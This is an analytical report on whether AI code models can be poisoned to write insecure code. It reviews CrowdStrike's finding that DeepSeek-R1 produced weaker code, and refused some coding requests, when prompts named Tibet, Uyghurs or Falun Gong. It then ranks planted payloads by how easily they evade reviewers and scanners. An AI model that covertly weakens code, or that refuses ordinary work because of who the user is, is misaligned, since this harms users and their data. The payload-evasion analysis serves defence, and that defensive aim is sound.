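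The earlier results also include a much larger effect, a rate of 42.1% for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, so this percentage presumably rests on fewer answers, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. However, the Islamic State is a poor test of Chinese political influence, because safety training in any country might make a model reluctant to help a terrorist group.

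CrowdStrike did not publish a rate for every version of the prompt, nor the rates for Western models given the same political references. If Western models also wrote worse code for Tibet, the cause would probably be unrelated to Chinese politics. The significant results for Uyghurs and Falun Gong may combine many versions of the prompt, which would make them more reliable than the Tibet example, but readers can't check this from the report.

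#### Two examples

In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for PHP code to process payments. R1 wrote secure code when the prompt had no political reference. When the prompt said the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 hard-coded secret values, read the user's data insecurely, and produced invalid PHP.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The website worked, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administration page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, passwords were hashed insecurely or not at all. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws. The report doesn't give the number of runs for either request, so the size of this difference is unclear.

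These examples look different from the payloads in the poisoning experiments. An attacker usually wants one specific weakness in code that still works. R1's code had several unrelated mistakes, and the payment code would have failed as soon as someone ran it. This suggests a general drop in quality more than a planted payload, although two examples are too few to be sure.

#### Possible explanations

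CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify the cause. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour has harmful effects elsewhere. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training R1 to comply might have taught it to associate certain groups with negative traits, which might then have affected its code.

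Two later studies make parts of this explanation more plausible. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave harmful answers when the system prompt was about coding, so a behaviour can depend on context even if nobody designed a trigger. But the study shows what training on insecure code can cause, while CrowdStrike's explanation is about why a model writes insecure code.

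*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed consistently from those of the other models, most of which were Western, but its answers on sensitive US topics did not. R1 therefore treats Chinese political topics differently, at least in conversation. The version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference, so a result for one copy of R1 may not apply to another.

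R1 also refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases, R1 planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then declined to help. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so the refusals must come from the weights. They show that training affected how R1 responds to the name, but openly refusing a request is very different from secretly weakening the code.

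Tom's Hardware lists other theories from the Washington Post. One is deliberate sabotage, and another is that R1 learned from more and better code for US projects than for Tibetan ones. A third is that DeepSeek put extra effort into code for American customers, since that code was the most secure in the test. DeepSeek had not replied to the newspaper's questions when the article appeared.

#### Replies to the report

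Some readers treated the report as evidence of a security threat. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, said the report highlighted growing threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from China's open models. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine US security.

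Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, was more sceptical. He suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out particularly bad results, because it gave the vulnerability rate for only one very specific scenario. He also noted that a Western open model produced vulnerable code in 16% of baseline cases, not far below R1's 19%. He thought LaHood's comments were not entirely justified on technical grounds.

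In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reported being unable to reproduce the effect, but cautioned that the approach might have caused the failure. A commenter pointed out that R1 wrote insecure code about 85% of the time in this test even without political references.

That baseline is more than four times CrowdStrike's, so the two tests must have used very different tasks or standards. The high baseline also makes the failed attempt less informative, because if 85% of answers already count as insecure, the rate can't rise by much and a small effect would be hard to see. The attempt therefore weakens CrowdStrike's result but doesn't refute it.

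### What would show intent?

A larger test of R1 could establish whether political references make its code less secure. It would need many more answers per prompt, the same prompts for Western models, and published results for every version. But even a clear effect could be an unintended result of training.

Evidence of intent would have to come from the training process. Investigators might find files in the training data that pair a trigger with insecure code and use the secure version everywhere else. They might trace those files to one account, or find instructions to the people who prepared the data. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't make these checks.

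Without such evidence, the R1 report does not confirm a planted weakness. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about this kind of behaviour "largely without evidence". Whatever the cause, CrowdStrike advises companies to test an assistant in the environment where they will use it, because general benchmarks don't contain the names, customers and projects that appear in the companies' prompts.

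## Which classes are both easy to miss and widely exploitable?

A team can decide where to look for insecure code without knowing whether anyone planted it. The table below compares 13 payloads on four points. A "plain scanner" is a static analyser with its default rules. The last column shows whether an attacker can reuse one method against unrelated programs.

The letters show the type of evidence. M means measured in an experiment or a count of real cases, I means inferred from how the weakness works or from a tool's documentation, and U means unknown.

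| Payload | Visible to a reviewer? | Visible to a plain scanner? | What the attacker needs | One method for many programs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 18.5% of survey respondents found an AES flaw (M) | Yes (I) | The ciphertext (I) | No, the leak depends on the data (I) |
| MD5 for passwords | 21% found it unprompted, 61% when asked to look for security problems (M) | Yes (I) | A stolen password database (I) | Yes, after a separate theft each time (I) |
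| Certificate validation off | U | Yes (I) | A position on the network (I) | Yes, for all traffic passing that position (I) |
| SQL injection | 65% found it (M) | Sometimes (I) | A way to send text to the program (I) | Often (I) |
| Command injection | U | Sometimes (I) | A way to send text to the program (I) | Often (I) |
| Cross-site scripting through Jinja2 | Probably not (I) | Yes (I) | A victim who opens the page (I) | Partly, since each site needs its own victims (I) |
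| Path traversal | U | Semgrep flagged 40% of files with the payload (M) | Control over a file name (I) | Often (I) |
| Unsafe deserialization | U | Yes, along with harmless calls (I) | A way to supply the data (I) | Yes in a shared framework (M), less so in one company's code (I) |
| Attacker's package | Probably not (I) | No (I) | A developer who installs it (I) | Yes (M) |
| Missing login check | Access control in Chromium OS: 8 caught, 58 missed (M) | No (I) | The page's address (I) | Yes, if the address is easy to guess (I) |
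| Missing ownership check | The same counts (M) | No (I) | Usually an account (I) | No (I) |
| Faulty input check | 21% found a missing check on a number (M) | Some URL checks (I) | Depends on the check (I) | U |
| Use after free | 3 caught, 62 missed in Chromium OS (M) | Sometimes (I) | Control over the reused memory (I) | Only if many people run the same program (I) |

The reviewer figures come from studies with different participants and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the classes. The Chromium OS counts are not detection rates.

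Most of the scanner column is inferred, because documentation shows only that a rule exists. In Munir and colleagues' test, a data-flow analyser missed about two thirds of the vulnerable answers.

Importing a package the attacker controls comes closest to being both easy to miss and widely exploitable. The import looks ordinary, analysers have no dependable rule for it, and the same package works in every program that installs it. A missing login check is similar if the unprotected page has a common address such as `/admin`. ECB encryption and disabled certificate validation are much easier to catch, because a simple rule finds the usual form even when people overlook it.

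A team can therefore leave settings such as `MODE_ECB` and `verify=False` mostly to a scanner. Its reviewers can then spend more time on new dependencies, on functions that load or change a user's records, and on input that passes through many steps before reaching a query or command.

### Estimating the number of exposed programs

A simple model shows how these points combine:

exposed programs = N × a × s × r

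N is the number of programs for which the model suggests the payload, and a is the share whose developers accept it. Of those, s is the share in which the payload survives review and other checks, and r is the share of the survivors that an attacker can reach. The percentages and counts in this table are invented.

| Step | Certificate validation off | Injectable query |
|---|---|---|
| Programs for which the model suggests the payload (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
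| Share accepted (a) | 50% | 50% |
| Share that survives review (s) | 60% | 40% |
| Share that an attacker can reach (r) | 2% | 30% |
| **Exposed programs** | **60** | **600** |
| With a scanner that removes nine in ten of each | 6 | 60 |
| With a scanner that removes nine in ten certificate flaws but three in ten queries | 6 | 420 |

Reviewers find the query more often in this example, but it still exposes ten times as many programs as the certificate flaw, because anyone who can open a public website can try to exploit it. A scanner that removes nine in ten of both payloads leaves that ratio unchanged. If the scanner often fails to trace where the query's text came from, as in the last row, the query exposes 70 times as many programs.

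The calculation assumes that the scanner works as well on the queries reviewers miss as on the rest. In practice, both may miss the same queries, such as those whose input passes through several files. If reviewers miss every query that the scanner misses, 10% of the accepted queries survive instead of 4%, and 150 programs are exposed instead of 60. A scanner also protects only the teams that run it. If half of all teams run it, and the scanner's misses are independent of the reviewers', 330 programs remain exposed.

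The share of programs an attacker can reach depends on the attacker. The 2% figure for the certificate flaw might be right for someone who runs a few Wi-Fi networks, but an attacker who controls a large internet provider might reach 40%. Without a scanner, the flaw would then expose 1,200 programs instead of 60, twice as many as the query does.

A team can often lower the reachable share without finding the flaw. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, who works on vulnerability management at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, urges agencies to focus on internet-facing systems and to divide their networks into segments. Taking an internal tool off the public internet protects it from outsiders even if it contains an unnoticed injection flaw. This does little against a malicious package, which is already running inside the network and can contact the attacker itself. Gazlay's recommendation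 to know what data leaves a system is more useful against that payload.

Researchers have measured only part of the formula. Oh and colleagues measured acceptance, and the review experiments give rough values for one of the checks. Nobody has measured how many working programs receive suggestions from a poisoned model, or how many of the resulting flaws attackers can reach. A team can use the formula to compare defences, but not to predict the number of victims.

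It also counts every exposed program, including those that would have had the flaw anyway. For SQL injection, Oh and colleagues' results suggest that most would have.

### Common payloads, missing checks and packages

An attacker who wants many victims needs a payload that suits many programs, such as a well-known weakness, but analysers usually have rules for well-known weaknesses. For example, `verify=False` means the same thing in a payroll program and a weather app, so one rule finds it in both.

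Altered payloads can get past such rules, but they are probably less plausible, because a developer who has often seen the plain line may wonder why the assistant wrote something more complicated.

A missing ownership check leaves no suspicious line for a scanner to find, but an attacker has to study each program separately to exploit it. Downloading every invoice from one shop doesn't help with the next, which has different URLs and access rules. This payload therefore suits an attacker targeting a particular victim.

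Malicious packages spread much faster. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) describes npm campaigns that delivered malicious code during installation. One campaign spread by itself to hundreds of packages and exposed many credentials before defenders contained it. These attacks didn't depend on a code model, but they show how quickly a package can give an attacker access.

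Malicious packages also leave public evidence, so a registry can remove them. The attacker can reach nearly every program that installs the package, but few new programs install it after the registry removes it. An injectable query in a private program can stay exploitable for years because no outsider sees the source code.

### Which weaknesses do attackers exploit?

Two public MITRE lists rank weaknesses found in real software. The *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks them by how many vulnerabilities they caused in a set of 39,080 CVE records and how severe those vulnerabilities were on average. The *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) applies the same scoring to 182 records, covering June 2024 to June 2025, from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, which contains only vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

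| Weakness, with CWE number | Rank in the Top 25 | Exploited vulnerabilities | Rank among exploited weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (79) | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| SQL injection (89) | 2 | 4 | Below 10 |
| Missing authorization (862) | 4 | 0 | – |
| Path traversal (22) | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Use after free (416) | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| OS command injection (78) | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Unsafe deserialization (502) | 15 | 11 | 5 |
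| Improper input validation (20) | 18 | 2 | Below 10 |
| Missing authentication (306) | 21 | 11 | 4 |

Cross-site scripting leads the Top 25 by a wide margin. @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026) lists scores of 60.38 for cross-site scripting and 7.85 for command injection. Yet attackers exploited almost three times as many command injection vulnerabilities as cross-site scripting ones.

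MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) suggests several reasons for such differences. Some weaknesses are easier to exploit, some give attackers a more useful result, and some attacks are easier to detect. Command injection and unsafe deserialization can let an attacker run code on a server, which is usually more useful than running a script in one visitor's browser.

Missing authentication, such as a page with no login check, accounts for 11 exploited vulnerabilities, and missing authorization accounts for none. Part of the difference may be real, because an attacker can exploit missing authentication without an account, often by sending the same request to every copy of a product. But MITRE warns that attacks on authorization are hard to detect without knowledge of the specific application. A customer's request for someone else's invoice looks like any other request,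 so the count of zero may partly reflect attacks that nobody noticed.

Flawed certificate validation and weak encryption appear in neither ranking. Attacks that exploit them may also be hard to observe, because the victim's server may record nothing unusual when someone intercepts a connection on the network or cracks stolen passwords on their own computer.

The rankings also depend on the period and the labels. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) summarises a CISA review that lists SQL injection among the main causes of real compromises and improper input validation as the most frequent weakness in the catalogue. MITRE's count for improper input validation is only two. CISA's review covers a catalogue of more than 1,400 entries, while MITRE's ranking covers about a year of them. "Improper input validation" is also such a broad label that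 one analyst may use it where another chooses a narrower one.

#### Why neither list measures planted code

Under CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a vulnerability can enter the catalogue only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. A flaw in a company's own payroll program would normally have no CVE identifier, because CVE records describe publicly known vulnerabilities. Developers use coding assistants to write a great deal of such private software.

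The CWE label also doesn't show how the mistake got into the program. If a poisoned model suggested a query vulnerable to SQL injection and the query ended up in a published product, it would count under CWE-89 along with accidental ones. A rise in that category could come from poisoning, ordinary carelessness or better reporting.

Changes in labelling alone can change the rankings. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition stopped converting labels to a smaller standard set. Four weaknesses that the old method left unranked, including the classic buffer overflow, could then enter the list.

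CISA's catalogue also misses many attacks on published software. Gale cites the security company VulnCheck, which found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its catalogue that year. Gale's company, Oligo, sells a product that detects attacks on running programs, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap.

Both lists are skewed towards flaws in widely used products. Exploiting a use-after-free can take weeks of work on one program, which is worthwhile if millions of people run it. The same work would gain an attacker much less if a code model had introduced the flaw into one company's internal tool. The high rank of memory errors therefore doesn't make them the best choice for an attacker who is poisoning a model.

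Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports CISA's finding that most compromises came from criminals who scanned the internet for known vulnerabilities. A scan for an outdated product would miss a new flaw in a private program, but a general probe for injection might find it. Whoever poisoned the model would also know which kind of flaw to try first.

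### Severity and scale

Severity is the harm an attacker can do in one program, while scale is the number of programs in which the same attack works. Either can make a payload very harmful, but the formula above estimates only scale.

Suppose the developers of 5,000 programs use ECB because a code model suggested it. In nearly all of the programs, the encrypted data contains few repeated blocks or no attacker ever gets a copy. But one program, used by a clinic, encrypts each patient's diagnosis as a separate 16-byte block. An attacker who steals the clinic's backups and knows one patient's diagnosis can identify every other patient who has it. Across the 5,000 programs, ECB exposes almost nobody, but the harm to that clinic's patients is severe.

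Command injection in a thousand small hobby sites would give an attacker a thousand machines for mining cryptocurrency or attacking other targets, even if each server held nothing valuable. A defender who looked at only one site would probably underestimate the problem.

An attacker can also give up scale by choosing a trigger that appears only in one company's files. N might then be five programs, and the exposure formula would give a tiny result. But the attacker may have chosen that company because they already have its encrypted backups or access to its network, so almost every accepted payload would be useful to them.

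Standard severity scores don't settle these cases. CVSS, the usual system, rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10, but in a review quoted by Gale, CISA says that the score "reflects theoretical severity, not real-world impact". A score for the ECB flaw alone wouldn't reflect how sensitive the clinic's data is. Kovacs (2026) reports in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* that, under a new directive, US federal agencies must prioritise vulnerabilities by real-world risk.

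For published software, whether attackers already exploit a flaw is good evidence of that risk. A newly planted flaw in private code has no such history, so a team that worked only from known attacks would rank it last. For its own programs, the team has to consider what data each one holds, who might want it and what access those people may already have. The clinic should fix ECB immediately, even though neither of MITRE's rankings includes weak encryption.
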